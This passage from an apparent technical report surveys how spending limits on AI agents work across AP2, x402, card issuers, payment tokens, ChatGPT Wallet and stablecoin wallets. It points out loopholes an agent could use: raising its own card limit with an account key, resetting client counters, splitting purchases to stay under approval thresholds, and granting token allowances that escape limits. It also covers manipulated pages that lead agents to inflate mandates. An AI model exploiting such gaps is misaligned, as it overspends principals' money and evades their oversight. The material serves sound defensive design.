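AP2 makes the agent responsible for preventing a second payment on the same mandate. After presenting a mandate, the agent must not present it again unless it receives a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. The requirement therefore falls on the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker, rather than on the firms that could refuse the second payment.

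To make the agent's side more reliable, AP2 suggests that ordinary code hold the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it. AP2 also requires that the language model be unable to alter the receipts. The check works as long as the model can't reach the key by another route, but the credential provider still relies on software that someone else runs.

A budget offers better protection, because the credential provider MUST check constraints. A user who wants to spend no more than $200 altogether could add a $200 budget and allow a single use. The first payment would bring the total to $199, and the second would fail, as long as the credential provider checks and updates the total in a single step.

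Taken literally, the rule about failed attempts would also stop a monthly mandate after its first successful payment, making recurrence useless. Aviv and colleagues more clearly state what seems to be the intended rule, which is that a closed mandate can authorise only one payment. An open mandate can support several closed ones if its recurrence and budget constraints permit this and the payments together stay within every limit.

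The AP2 v0.2 specification describes passing a mandate from one agent to another as possible in principle but outside its scope. An agent that hires a second agent for part of a task therefore has no standard way to hand over, say, $200 of a $1,000 budget. The second agent can't use the original mandate, which works only with the first agent's key. Either the first agent makes the payments on the second agent's behalf, or the user signs another mandate with its own limit and total.

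### Cents and dollars

A limit can also fail because two programs interpret the same number differently. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of minor units, which are cents for US dollars. The full sample mandate follows this rule, with a maximum of 20000 ($200) and a payment of 19900 ($199) for the trainers.

As of late August 2026, the short example next to the definition still had a maximum of 100.50, which isn't a whole number and looks like dollars. The budget's definition gives no unit, and its example is 1000.00. A developer might reasonably conclude that amount ranges are in cents and budgets are in dollars, or that both are in cents and the examples are wrong.

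If the user's wallet writes a $1,000 budget as 1000.00 and the credential provider reads it as 1,000 cents, the limit becomes $10. The agent's purchases start to fail, and someone will probably notice the same day. If the wallet instead writes 100000, meaning cents, and the credential provider reads it as dollars, the limit becomes $100,000. Ordinary purchases still go through, so people might notice the mistake only after the agent has spent far too much.

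A strict program would reject 100.50 as an amount range, because that field must hold a whole number, but would accept 1000.00 as a budget, which can be any number. Stating the unit in the budget's definition and correcting the example would remove most of the risk. Until then, a firm can test its software by setting a $1 budget and attempting a $2 payment.

### Paying for use with x402

The name x402 comes from the web's status code 402, "payment required". The agent's client, the program that sends its web requests, first requests something such as a weather forecast from a server. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, including the price, accepted token and payment address. The client signs a payment on those terms and repeats the request with the signature attached. The server checks the payment, often through a facilitator, a service that verifies payments and submits them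 to the blockchain. The server then delivers the forecast and collects the money.

In the basic scheme, "exact", the buyer's signature covers a fixed amount, the recipient, a deadline and a one-time number. On blockchains such as Base, the program that controls the token records the one-time number and rejects any further payment that uses it. AP2 mostly leaves preventing reuse to the agent.

Fixed prices don't suit services whose cost depends on use, such as a language model that charges by the length of its answer. The "upto" scheme lets the buyer authorise a maximum, and the server charges for actual use afterwards. For example, an agent might authorise up to 50 cents for a summary of a long document. If the summary costs 12 cents, the server collects 12 cents and can't collect the other 38 later, because it can use the authorisation only once.

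The payment program rejects any charge above 50 cents, however long the summary is. Within that maximum, the buyer depends on the server to measure use honestly. A server that did 12 cents' worth of work could still charge the full 50 cents, and the payment record wouldn't show the overcharge. When a buyer can't verify the metering, it is safest to assume that every "upto" payment will cost the maximum.

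Neither scheme adds up payments, so the client has to keep a running total. With "upto", the client should reserve the maximum of each authorisation until the server reports the actual charge or the authorisation expires.

An x402 payment can also be made under an AP2 mandate. AP2 offers sample software in which an agent pays through x402 while its user is away, and AP2's designers intend to align the two protocols more closely. The mandate could then supply the overall budget that x402 lacks, as long as the credential provider tracks the total spent.

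### Limits in the client and on the server

Client software can count everything the agent buys through it, from any seller. With a $10 daily limit in the client, an agent that uses 20 paid services can spend at most $10 a day in total. If each service sets its own $10 daily limit instead, the agent can spend up to $200 a day.

A client limit usually sits on the same machine as the agent, which may be able to change the limit, reset the counter or pay with different software. The agent might reset the counter without bad intent, for example by reinstalling the client to fix an error and deleting the spending record in the process. The deployer has to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, as in the wallet design that Philips recommends.

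A limit on the seller's server avoids these problems, because the buyer's agent normally has no access to the server's records. Uddin and colleagues tested a payment system of this kind, in which a single seller refused requests above $100 a day. But a seller knows only about its own sales. It also earns money from each one, so it has little reason to enforce a buyer's limit strictly unless a contract or the payment protocol requires it. A seller may also mistake one buyer with several accounts for several customers.

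AP2 puts the main spending check with the credential provider, which can count payments across many merchants, unlike a single merchant, and keeps records the agent can't edit. It can't count payments that don't go through it. A principal can still set a limit in the client as a first check, since that can stop a runaway loop before any request leaves the machine.

### What a valid signature leaves open

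Aviv and colleagues analysed five ways of deploying AP2 v0.2 and catalogued 48 security threats. They concluded that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because the agent may have relied on manipulated information when it signed.

AP2 allows for the possibility that an agent may be misled into a poor purchase. It states that the worst-case financial and logical effects are "strictly bounded" because the merchant and the credential provider still enforce the constraints. For example, an agent might buy the wrong trainers because of a false product description. The mandate would be valid and the user would have shoes they didn't want, but they would lose no more than $200. That guarantee is useful to a principal whose main concern is the size of the loss.

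The guarantee holds only if nobody uses a mandate more often than the user intended or for a different purchase. According to Aviv and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found weaknesses of both kinds in version 0.1. Version 0.2 ties each closed mandate more firmly to its open mandate and to the merchant's order. Researchers have also proposed that the verifier confirm, at the moment of payment, that the mandate is unused and was issued for that merchant, order and transaction.

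The verifier has to confirm both that the mandate matches the order and that it is unused. Otherwise, someone could spend the mandate on the wrong order, or the user could pay for the same shoes twice. Confirming that a mandate is unused also takes a counter, which goes from zero to one and stays there. As with a budget, all the firms that might accept the mandate have to share the counter.

A check at the moment of payment doesn't help if the limit is wrong. Under AP2 the agent drafts the open mandate, including the maximum amount. If the user asked for trainers under $200 and a misled agent wrote $2,000, the trusted surface would show $2,000. A user who approved it without reading carefully would have signed a valid limit ten times too high, and every later check would enforce that limit. A wallet could reduce this risk by asking the user to type the maximum themselves, or by applying its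 own lower limit, set without the agent.

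## Limits on cards and card tokens given to agents

A principal can limit an agent's card spending without waiting for merchants to adopt a new protocol such as AP2. The card issuer enforces the limit by refusing charges, as issuers did long before agents had cards, and the merchant sees an ordinary card payment. How reliably the limit caps spending depends on which amount the issuer compares with it, and when.

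### From authorisation to settlement

When an issuer authorises a charge, it sets aside the expected amount from the cardholder's money or credit. The merchant later captures the charge, often when it ships the goods, by claiming a final amount. The card network then passes this claim to the issuer (clearing), and the issuer pays (settlement).

Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* explains that the amount of a payment isn't final until the merchant captures it, so the issuer can only compare an estimate with the spending limit at authorisation.

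Stripe is a payments company whose Issuing service lets businesses create cards. When a merchant requests a charge, Stripe first checks it against the card's spending controls and declines it if it breaks them. If the charge passes, Stripe can ask the business's server whether to approve it. According to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, this request includes the merchant, the amount and any notes that the business attached to the card, such as the agent's name or an order number. The server can then apply rules that the card doesn't have, such as limiting the agent to one supplier.

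By default, the server has two seconds to answer before Stripe falls back on the card's default rules. If the server goes offline, the business depends on the card's own limits, so those limits need to be strict enough to work alone.

### A card for one agent

Stripe suggests giving each agent its own virtual card, which is a card number without a physical card. The architecture firm from the earlier example could create one for its bookkeeper's agent that works only at software merchants, with limits of $300 per authorisation and $500 a month. The firm could freeze the card at any time. This would stop new authorisations, but charges the issuer has already approved would generally still clear.

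Other issuers offer similar settings. Cross River's *Velocity controls* lists daily, weekly, monthly, yearly and lifetime limits, along with a maximum number of transactions. A lifetime limit suits an agent with a single task.

Merchant categories are a crude way to control what an agent buys. Each merchant has a code for its type of business, so a card that works only with airlines and hotels can't pay for cloud computing. But the code doesn't identify the products being bought. If a large online marketplace has a single code, an agent that can buy printer paper there can also buy graphics cards. Stripe is testing limits by individual merchant, which would restrict where an agent can shop but not what it can buy there.

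A card's spending limit restrains an agent only if the agent cannot change it. Cross River lets cardholders set their own limits, which is convenient for a person on a budget but useless against an agent that can log in as the cardholder. Stripe lets businesses connect an agent to its systems so that the agent can create cards. Its guide suggests that agents track spending against a budget and ask for an increase, and it shows the command that changes a card's limit. That command requires the account's secret key. An agent with both the card and the key can raise its own limit, so the deployer should give the spending agent only the card.

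### How Stripe counts

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* says that the company adds up spending on a "best-effort basis" and that a purchase can take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total. Suppose a card has a $500 daily limit and an agent makes a $100 purchase every second. If each purchase took the full 30 seconds to appear, the agent could spend $3,000 on 30 purchases before the total included the first.

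That is a worst case, and few agents shop so fast. A limit on each authorisation isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on a total. A prepaid balance also helps, since an account with $1,000 in it shouldn't pay out $3,000. A card backed by credit lacks that protection. A principal who needs an exact total can keep one on the server that answers Stripe's real-time requests, as long as the server checks and updates the total in a single step.

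Stripe's daily, weekly and monthly spending limits reset at midnight UTC, which is 7 pm in New York in winter. An agent there could spend two days' allowances within minutes, one just before 7 pm and the other just after. Stripe's guide for agents says these limits cover "a rolling period", but they are calendar limits because they reset at a fixed time.

If the owner replaces a lost card, Stripe counts the old card's spending toward the new card's limit. A limit on a cardholder covers all of that cardholder's cards, so an agent can't exceed it by using a second card in the same name. Stripe converts foreign charges into the card's currency before comparing them with the limit, and it applies the strictest limit where several overlap.

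Stripe's default limits are easy to misread. A new card has a limit of $10,000 on each authorisation and, if its owner sets no spending limits, a separate limit of $500 a day. Going by the documentation's wording, the $500 default no longer applies if the owner adds only a limit of $40 a week for fast food, which is one of Stripe's own examples. The agent could then make any number of purchases in other categories, each of up to $10,000. Stripe warns that a limit on one category doesn't block the others, and an owner can avoid the problem by also setting a limit for all categories.

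### When the final amount is higher

Some merchants can't know the final price when they request authorisation. A restaurant adds the tip afterwards. A hotel may add parking or minibar charges at checkout. A fuel pump requests authorisation before the customer pumps any fuel, and some pumps request only $1 to confirm that the card works.

Suppose the architecture firm gives an agent a card with a $500 monthly limit to arrange a site visit. The agent, or an employee using the card it provides, makes four purchases in one day, before any of them settles.

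| Purchase | Authorised | Final | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | $300 | $345 | Parking and minibar |
| Fuel | $1 | $70 | The pump requested $1 to check the card |
| Team lunch | $90 | $105 | Tip |
| Drawing supplies | $100 | $100 | None |
| Total | $491 | $620 | |

The issuer approved $491, which is within the limit, but the firm owes $620. A "hard" cap on a card limits only the amounts that the issuer approves, and Stripe warns that merchants can later add tips and fees that take spending over the cap.

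Incremental authorisation closes some of the gap. The merchant requests a larger amount before capturing the charge, which gives the issuer a chance to refuse the increase. Stripe's *Increment an authorization* gives the example of a $10 authorisation raised to $15. An issuer can also approve part of a request, for example $60 of a $100 charge, so that the merchant knows how much it can safely supply.

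The issuer can't decline an offline charge when the card is used. A card terminal on a plane, for example, may accept a card without a connection and send in the charge after landing. Stripe also lists "force captures", in which a merchant claims money without a matching authorisation, among the transactions for businesses to track. The limit doesn't stop these charges, though the principal may be able to dispute them.

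One remedy is to set the limit below the most the owner is willing to spend. If final amounts never exceed authorised amounts by more than 20%, a limit of $416 keeps the final total below $500. No sensible margin covers a fuel pump that authorises $1 and then charges $70, so it is better to block fuel, hotels and restaurants on any card that doesn't need them. For a software subscription with a fixed price, the authorised and final amounts normally match, so the limit works much as the owner expects.

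### Single-use cards

Stripe can automatically cancel a virtual card after a set number of payments, according to Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*. An agent given a single-use card therefore can't buy anything else with it after the first payment.

A card limit that exactly matches the price is sometimes too low, because one purchase can produce more than one charge. Spendesk, which provides cards for company spending, tells customers that merchants may split a charge or make a small test authorisation before the real one. The test can reduce the card's balance enough that the purchase fails, so Spendesk advises customers to request a card with a slightly higher budget.

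A test can also trigger the lock before the real payment. *Create Single Use Virtual Cards*, from the card provider Fluz, advises customers to add a spending limit and a lock date if a second charge would be a real loss. It also recommends a lifetime limit over a daily or monthly one. A monthly limit may refresh while the card is locked, so if someone later unlocks it, a card that its owner thought was finished can be charged again.

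### Tokens for one seller

A virtual card works with any merchant that its rules allow. Stripe's Shared Payment Token lets a single named seller charge a stored payment method, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, without seeing the card number.

The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a maximum of 1000, which is $10 if the unit is cents, and expires 24 hours after its creation. Stripe records how much the seller has captured and deactivates the token once this reaches the maximum. The limit therefore applies to the total of all payments, so a seller could charge $4 and then $6, but nothing more. Customers of Lago, which sells billing software, can attach a token to an account. The software then charges each new invoice to the token until Stripe rejects a payment because the token has expired or reached its limit.

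According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent, not the user, sets the maximum to match the transaction total. "Agent" here means an application with its own Stripe account, so the firm behind it could have ordinary code calculate the maximum instead of a language model. Either way, the maximum mainly protects the buyer from the seller. It doesn't restrain the agent, which can create another token for the next seller. Each maximum applies only to its own token, so ten $10 tokens authorise $100 of spending.

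To limit an agent's total spending across tokens, the principal needs a limit on the payment method behind them. For example, an agent can create Shared Payment Tokens from a Stripe Issuing card. Each charge then draws on the card, so a $50 monthly limit on the card should stop the agent after five $10 purchases in a month, however many tokens it has created.

### Visa's and Mastercard's programmes

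The card networks have their own tokens for agents, through Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Stripe has extended its Shared Payment Tokens to work with them, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*. The Next Web reported that Visa's tokens for OpenAI's agents identify the agent behind each charge.

Identifying an agent doesn't limit its spending, though, and it is less clear how the networks' limits will work. In June, when Visa and OpenAI announced their plans, Axios reported that users would be able to set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. Global News added that the agent could use a customer's card only at merchants OpenAI had approved. The product had not yet launched, and these promises leave open whether a cap would apply to one purchase or to a running total, and who would keep that total.

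A limit on an agent's total spending covers only the payments that whoever counts them can see. Visa could count an agent's payments on Visa cards from several banks, but not those on a Mastercard. An issuer would see every charge to its own card, but none to another bank's. OpenAI could count its agent's payments on every card the agent uses, but not those made by a rival company's agent. The same question of who counts the payments arises for Mastercard Agent Pay. Whatever the networks decide, the issuer still authorises each charge, so any limit on the underlying card should continue to apply.

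### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet requires a security check for every purchase and hides the actual card details from the agent. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use it, through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

The user adds a card once and asks the agent to shop. Before payment, the wallet shows the merchant, items, total and card, and the user confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. According to The Paypers, the network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. OpenAI keeps a record of what the user approved.

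OpenAI calls the wallet "a new bar for secure payments by agents". Dellinger, in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet*, is less impressed and notes that Apple's and Google's wallets already use tokens and preserve card rewards. OpenAI's plan to let users delegate purchases entirely, within rules they set in advance, would be a bigger change. These rules could set spending limits, product categories or time periods, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) also reports. None of them is in the first release.

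| Credential | Who sets the limit | Who keeps the total | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe virtual card | The business or its customer | Stripe | One charge, or all charges in a period |
| Shared Payment Token | The agent application | Stripe | All charges by one seller until expiry |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user, under the plan with OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Unclear | Unclear, apart from the issuer's own limits | Unclear |
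| ChatGPT Wallet at launch | The user, by approving each purchase | Nobody within the wallet | One purchase |

### Approving each purchase

Approval lets a person see what the agent is buying, which a counter of total spending cannot show. A $200 limit allows a $150 purchase of either printer paper or rented computing power, but someone who reads the approval screen can refuse the computing power and might ask why the agent tried to buy it. This is useful if the concern is what an agent acquires, rather than how much it spends.

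However, this protection depends on the user reading the screen. A fingerprint proves that the user was there but doesn't prove that they checked the price. People who see the same prompt many times tend to stop reading it, and an agent that makes small, routine purchases will produce many prompts. The wallet also doesn't add up what the user has approved, so a user may spend $600 through thirty $20 approvals that each looked harmless.

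Approving very small payments one by one quickly becomes impractical. By Jin and colleagues' count, the average x402 buyer made about 689 payments in a month. At ten seconds each, approving them would take nearly two hours, while a $40 monthly limit would cover them all and take a minute to set. An agent that works overnight must also either wait until morning for approval or wake someone up.

Approving a payment also doesn't guarantee that the order will go through. OpenAI warns users of this and advises them to check the retailer's confirmation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. If the confirmation page fails and the agent tries again, the user sees a second request for the same item and has to work out whether it is a duplicate.

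Many people may want to approve purchases anyway, at least at first. In an American Bankers Association survey that Dellinger cites, 77% of respondents were concerned about giving an AI agent permission to make payments or other financial transactions for them. The survey measured attitudes, which may change as people use such agents, and it came from a trade group for banks, which have an interest in how people pay.

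A principal can combine the two methods. Suppose an agent may spend up to $200 a month and needs approval for any payment above $50. A person must then approve a $180 purchase, while a $12 one goes through without approval. The agent could avoid needing approval by splitting the $180 into four payments of $45, but they would still count towards the $200. A higher threshold means the agent interrupts someone less often, and the monthly limit caps how much it can misspend if the threshold is too high.

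### Disputes and refunds

Cards also let the cardholder dispute a charge after payment if the merchant charged the wrong amount or the cardholder didn't authorise the purchase. The cardholder may then get the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. In Stripe's example, a merchant gets authorisation for $75 but settles for $92. The business disputes the extra $17 and, if it wins, ends up paying the authorised $75. The business must submit the dispute within 110 days of clearing.

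Someone has to notice an overcharge before it can be disputed. Stripe suggests letting an agent compare the amounts, freeze a suspicious card and file the dispute. This could work well for a merchant's mistakes. It is a weaker safeguard against the agent's own mistakes, because an agent fooled by a fake product page may also see nothing wrong with the charge when it reviews the account. A separate program or a person should do that review.

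A dispute may also fail if the agent bought the wrong thing. Fortune reported that Visa plans to use essentially the same rules for agents' purchases as for others. Under those rules, the outcome depends on whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the purchase correctly. Suppose a user asks for running shoes and the agent orders the wrong size. The user intended to buy shoes and the merchant sent what the agent ordered, so neither criterion clearly supports a refund. Jack Forestell, a Visa executive, acknowledged that the rules might change for cases where both the consumer and the merchant had done their part.

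The law has a similar gap. In the US, a consumer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised charges on a credit card. But use by anyone with actual or apparent authority does not legally count as unauthorised, and a user who gave an agent the card may struggle to argue that the agent had no authority. The approval records that OpenAI keeps could help either side in such a dispute. If the agent simply bought the wrong item, the merchant's returns policy may be more useful.

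A refund can return the principal's money without taking back what the agent gained. If the shoes go back to the shop, both sides are where they started. But if the agent spent $300 on computing time and used it to process a large dataset, a successful dispute returns the $300 and the agent still has the results. The same is true of data it has downloaded or work a contractor has finished. The provider bears the cost and may close the account, but by then the agent may have had up to 110 days to use what it bought.

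## Limits enforced by wallet providers and smart contracts

Stablecoin payments, unlike card payments, have no chargebacks, so a wallet's limit has to work before the money leaves. Fireblocks, which provides digital-asset wallets to companies, warns that a badly written rule or an overfunded wallet can cause a permanent loss.

### A prepaid balance

The simplest cap is the wallet's balance. An agent whose wallet holds 50 USDC can spend at most 50 USDC unless someone adds more. The token's smart contract rejects any transfer larger than the sender's balance, so this cap needs no separate counter to track spending. Fireblocks calls the balance a "hard ceiling" and advises companies to give each agent only its working budget, which limits the loss even if every other rule is wrong.

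Each refill raises the ceiling, and the refill method determines how much a thief could take at once. If the owner tops the wallet up to 50 USDC every Monday, a thief can never take more than 50 USDC at once. If the owner instead starts with 50 USDC and adds another 50 USDC every Monday, an agent that spends nothing for ten weeks will have 550 USDC. An automatic refill whenever the balance falls below 10 USDC removes the wallet's cap, because the agent can spend everything in the account that funds it. Money from other people, including anything the agent earns, also raises the ceiling.

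The balance may be held in more than one place. Circle (2026), whose affiliates issue USDC, distinguishes in its funding instructions between money at the wallet's address, which is separate on each blockchain, and a second pool for very small payments. An agent with 40 USDC on one blockchain, 30 on another and 30 in the second pool can spend at most 100 USDC in total.

Under x402, the balance falls when a payment settles, not when the agent signs it. An agent with 50 USDC could sign a 10 USDC payment to each of eight sellers, but only five payments would settle. If the owner refilled the wallet before the other three signatures expired, those sellers could try again and collect another 30 USDC. By default, Fireblocks's agent software checks the balance before it requests a signature. This avoids some failed payments, but a wallet with enough money will still pay whatever the merchant charges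 unless another rule prevents it.

### The check before a signature

A wallet provider can apply more detailed rules if the agent cannot sign a payment without the provider's help, as Philips recommends. The provider checks each request against the owner's rules and the record of past payments, then either helps sign the payment or refuses.

Circle splits each wallet's signing key into two shares, and a signature requires both. The agent sees neither share. Circle can't move the money without the user's authorisation, but the user can't sign without Circle, so Circle can refuse a payment. According to *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that also provides wallets, keeps its agent wallets' keys in isolated hardware, away from the language model.

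Both companies say that users have custody of these wallets. These wallets differ from ones whose owner holds the whole key and can sign without any firm's help. Circle's command-line tool can also import wallets of the second kind, but Circle warns that its spending policies don't apply to them.

The provider also has to check the message it signs, because an agent could describe a payment as $5 and attach a message that transfers $500. In the protocol that Wang describes, the program that holds the key reads the recipient and amount from the message itself, not from the agent's description. If the program can't interpret the message, it asks the owner. The guarantee fails if the agent can skip this check by calling the signing function directly.

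### Circle's four limits

Circle limits how much USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin, an agent can move. An owner who sets a global limit must choose amounts for a single transaction, a day, a week and a month, and none may be larger than the next. This rule catches some typing errors. For example, if the weekly limit is 2,000 USDC, Circle rejects a daily limit of 5,000 USDC because the agent would reach the weekly limit first.

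Circle's *CLI command reference* gives an example with limits of 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. The windows are rolling, so an agent can't spend one day's limit just before midnight and another just after. An agent spending as fast as possible would reach the weekly limit in four days. It could resume on day 8, when the first day's payments leave the seven-day window, and would reach the monthly limit on day 16.

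An owner can add separate limits for one blockchain, and for each of the four caps, the stricter of the global and blockchain limits applies. If the global limits are 50 USDC per transaction and 100 a day, and the blockchain's limits are 20 and 200, the agent can spend up to 20 USDC per transaction and 100 a day on that blockchain.

If the owner sets no transfer limit, the default is 100 USDC a month. Circle's documentation is unclear about whether an agent gets one such allowance in total or one for each blockchain. Circle says that a blockchain with neither a global limit nor its own limit "uses the 100 USDC monthly default", which could mean a separate 100 USDC on each. But Circle also describes budgets as "EVM-wide and not blockchain-specific", which suggests a single total shared across EVM blockchains (those that run the same kind of programs as Ethereum).

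Circle's default spending limit is 100 USDC a month, which may apply to each blockchain separately or to all of them together. An agent with money on Base, Polygon and Arbitrum, three of the blockchains Circle supports, could therefore spend 300 USDC a month if the limits are separate, but only 100 USDC if the limit is shared. An owner can check by sending 60 USDC on Base and then 60 USDC on Polygon to another address they control. The second transfer should fail if the limit is shared.

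The transfer limits on Circle's agent wallets count only USDC and EURC, but the wallets also accept other tokens, such as ether, Ethereum's own currency. The owner can avoid this gap by funding the wallet only with USDC and EURC.

### Coinbase, Fireblocks and Amazon

Coinbase offers a limit per call, which applies to a single payment, and a limit per session. Its examples are $0.05 and $5, which would allow 100 payments per session at the maximum price. The owner sets both limits in the wallet's interface, and the agent can't change them. Coinbase's FAQ does not explain which program refuses a payment over the limit or when a new session begins. If each run of the agent starts a new session, an agent that runs 20 times a day could spend $100 a day.

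Fireblocks checks each request from an agent against policy rules before signing. The rules can cap single transactions and hourly or daily spending, restrict the recipients, and require a person to approve large payments. Fireblocks' own agent software doesn't limit single payments or spending over time. Because the rules are outside the agent's machine, they still apply if an attacker takes over that machine. Fireblocks also recommends a separate vault, or wallet account, for each agent, so that one compromised agent can't spend another's money.

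Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers AgentCore payments, which adds a spending budget to wallets from Coinbase or Privy, a wallet company owned by Stripe. The service checks each request against a session budget before signing, according to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*. If signing fails after the service has deducted the payment, it restores the amount to the budget. AWS described the service as a preview whose features might change.

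AWS requires each AgentCore session to expire after 15 to 480 minutes but makes the session's spending limit optional. The limit also resets with each new session. In an example from AWS, a session lasts an hour and allows $100, so 24 consecutive sessions would allow $2,400 a day. Developers may also create sessions without noticing, because AWS's command-line tool creates one automatically unless they name an existing session.

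| Provider | Limits | When the allowance returns | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Transaction, day, week and month | As old payments leave each rolling window | Someone with access to the wallet session and the emailed code |
| Coinbase | Call and session | When a new session starts | The user, in the wallet's interface |
| Fireblocks | Transaction, hour or day, and wallet balance | With each new period, but only a refill restores the balance | Policy administrators, with two approvers recommended |
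| AgentCore | Session (optional) | When a new session starts | A role that cannot make payments |

Of the four, only Fireblocks presents the wallet balance as part of the limit, but an agent can't spend more than the wallet holds with any of them. This matters most for Coinbase and AgentCore, whose session limits don't restrict how many sessions an agent uses.

### Permission to withdraw later

An agent can give away money without making a payment, by letting another address withdraw it. ERC-20, the standard for most tokens on Ethereum, lets a token's owner approve another address, called the spender, to withdraw up to a set amount. This permission is called a token allowance. The spender can withdraw the money immediately or months later, in one payment or several, without the owner signing again.

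Exchanges that run as programs on a blockchain depend on allowances. To swap 40 USDC for another token, the agent first authorizes the exchange's contract to withdraw 40 USDC. It then requests the swap, and the contract takes the USDC and sends back the other token. Some applications request a much larger allowance, or an effectively unlimited one, so that the user won't need to approve a new allowance for the next swap.

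Circle counts an approval toward the spending limit at its full amount when the agent submits it. That may be Circle's last chance to refuse, because the spender can withdraw the money later without sending Circle a request. If the limit counted only transfers, an agent with a 100 USDC monthly limit could approve a spender for 5,000 USDC without using any of the limit. Under Circle's rule, an approval for 80 USDC uses up 80 USDC of the limit even if the spender takes only 5. Circle advises owners to approve only what each spender needs.

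Circle states that its policies "don't revoke existing allowances". Suppose an agent allows a spender to withdraw up to 500 USDC in June, and the owner lowers the monthly limit to 50 USDC in July. The spender can still withdraw the 500 USDC if the wallet has the money. To prevent this, the owner has to set the allowance to zero or move the money out of the wallet. A spender who sees the change coming may withdraw the money before it takes effect.

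Lists of permitted contracts provide less protection than they seem to. Circle's contract allowlist checks which contract the agent calls. To approve a spender for USDC, the agent calls the USDC contract, whoever the spender is. An owner who allows that contract therefore allows approvals to any spender, unless a separate rule restricts recipients.

The agent may not need to send an approval transaction. Under ERC-2612, an extension of ERC-20 that USDC supports, a token's owner can grant an allowance by signing a message called a permit, which someone else submits to the blockchain. A wallet provider that checks transactions but signs any message would miss the permit. Circle's tool can sign messages, and its guide to spending policies does not mention permits, so a careful owner would test a permit with a small amount.

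An allowance can also cap an agent's spending. The owner can keep the money in their own wallet and approve the agent's address for 100 USDC. The token contract reduces the allowance with each withdrawal, so it works as a lifetime limit that no wallet provider has to enforce. However, if the owner lowers the allowance from 100 to 50 USDC, the agent could withdraw 150 USDC in total by taking 100 just before the change and 50 after it. ERC-20 recommends setting the allowance to zero first, and the owner should then check whether the agent has already withdrawn anything before approving the new amount.

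Coinbase's Spend Permissions let a named spender take up to a set amount per period, for example 20 USDC a day, until an end date. According to AWS, they are one of two ways users of AgentCore can delegate spending to an agent. The user can revoke the permission or withdraw the money without asking AWS or the developer.

### Smart-contract accounts and session keys

An ordinary Ethereum account has one private key, and whoever holds it can move everything in the account. A smart-contract account is a program on the blockchain that holds money and has its own rules for which signatures to accept, so the owner can give an agent a key that works only for certain payments.

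ERC-4337, which has been in use on Ethereum since 2023, is a standard way to send requests to these accounts.

1. The agent signs a request, such as a transfer of 20 USDC to a certain address.
2. A service called a bundler collects requests and submits them to a shared contract, the EntryPoint.
3. The EntryPoint asks the account's program whether the signature is valid. The program's answer can include a start time and an expiry time.
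4. If the signature is valid, the EntryPoint passes the request to the account, which makes the transfer. If the transfer would break a rule in the account's program, it fails and the 20 USDC stays where it is.

A session key is a temporary key that the account accepts for a limited purpose. The owner gives the agent this key and keeps the main key elsewhere. For example, the session key might allow the agent to send up to 20 USDC a day to two data suppliers until six o'clock on Friday. A thief who stole it on Thursday could send money only to those suppliers, and only until the key expired. A session key's limit does not necessarily reset each time the agent runs. If the contract sets a fixed total for the key, that total is a lifetime limit.

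ERC-4337 leaves the spending rules to the account's developer. Another standard, ERC-7579, lets developers add them as modules. A validator module accepts or rejects signatures, and a hook module runs before and after a payment, so it can compare the balances and cancel the payment if it is too large. ERC-7715 proposes a common way for an application to request limited permissions from a wallet, which the wallet can show to the user before granting them.

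A blockchain processes transactions in a single order, which avoids most of the problem of simultaneous payments. However, the EntryPoint contract validates all the requests in a bundle before it carries any of them out. If a developer writes a contract that checks the limit during validation but updates the spending counter only during payment, it could approve several requests that together exceed the limit.

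Since May 2025, an Ethereum change called EIP-7702 has let an ordinary account use a smart contract's code, so an owner doesn't always need to open a new account. But anyone with the account's original private key still has full control and can replace that code. If the agent has ever had that key, perhaps in a configuration file, giving it a limited session key offers no protection.

### Public rules and private rules

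Anyone can read a smart contract's code and usually work out its limits. A supplier can check in advance that an agent has enough allowance left to pay, and the owner doesn't have to trust a company's account of how the limit works. Attackers can use the same information to see which wallets are worth attacking. A wallet provider's rules are usually private. The owner can look up the settings but can't inspect the program that applies them, so the question about Circle's default is hard to answer without a test.

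To revoke a session key, the owner must send a transaction signed with the main key, and someone has to pay the network fee. The session key keeps working until the blockchain processes the transaction, which usually takes seconds. A wallet provider can revoke access immediately by changing its own records, but it can't recall a payment it has already signed. It may also have staff who can help an owner who has lost a password.

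The two kinds of limit also fail in different ways. If a provider's service goes down, the agent can't get a signature and has to stop paying, which is inconvenient but doesn't directly cost the owner money. If an attacker takes over the provider's systems, every customer's limits may be at risk. A contract doesn't depend on any particular company to keep working, but any mistake in its code also stays in effect. Some developers make contracts upgradable so they can fix mistakes, but then whoever controls the upgrades can also remove the limit.

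A contract on one blockchain can't directly track spending on another, but a wallet provider that signs transactions on both can keep a single total. For an agent that works on several blockchains, it makes sense for the provider to limit total spending and for a contract to limit each account in case the provider's check fails.

### Who can raise a limit

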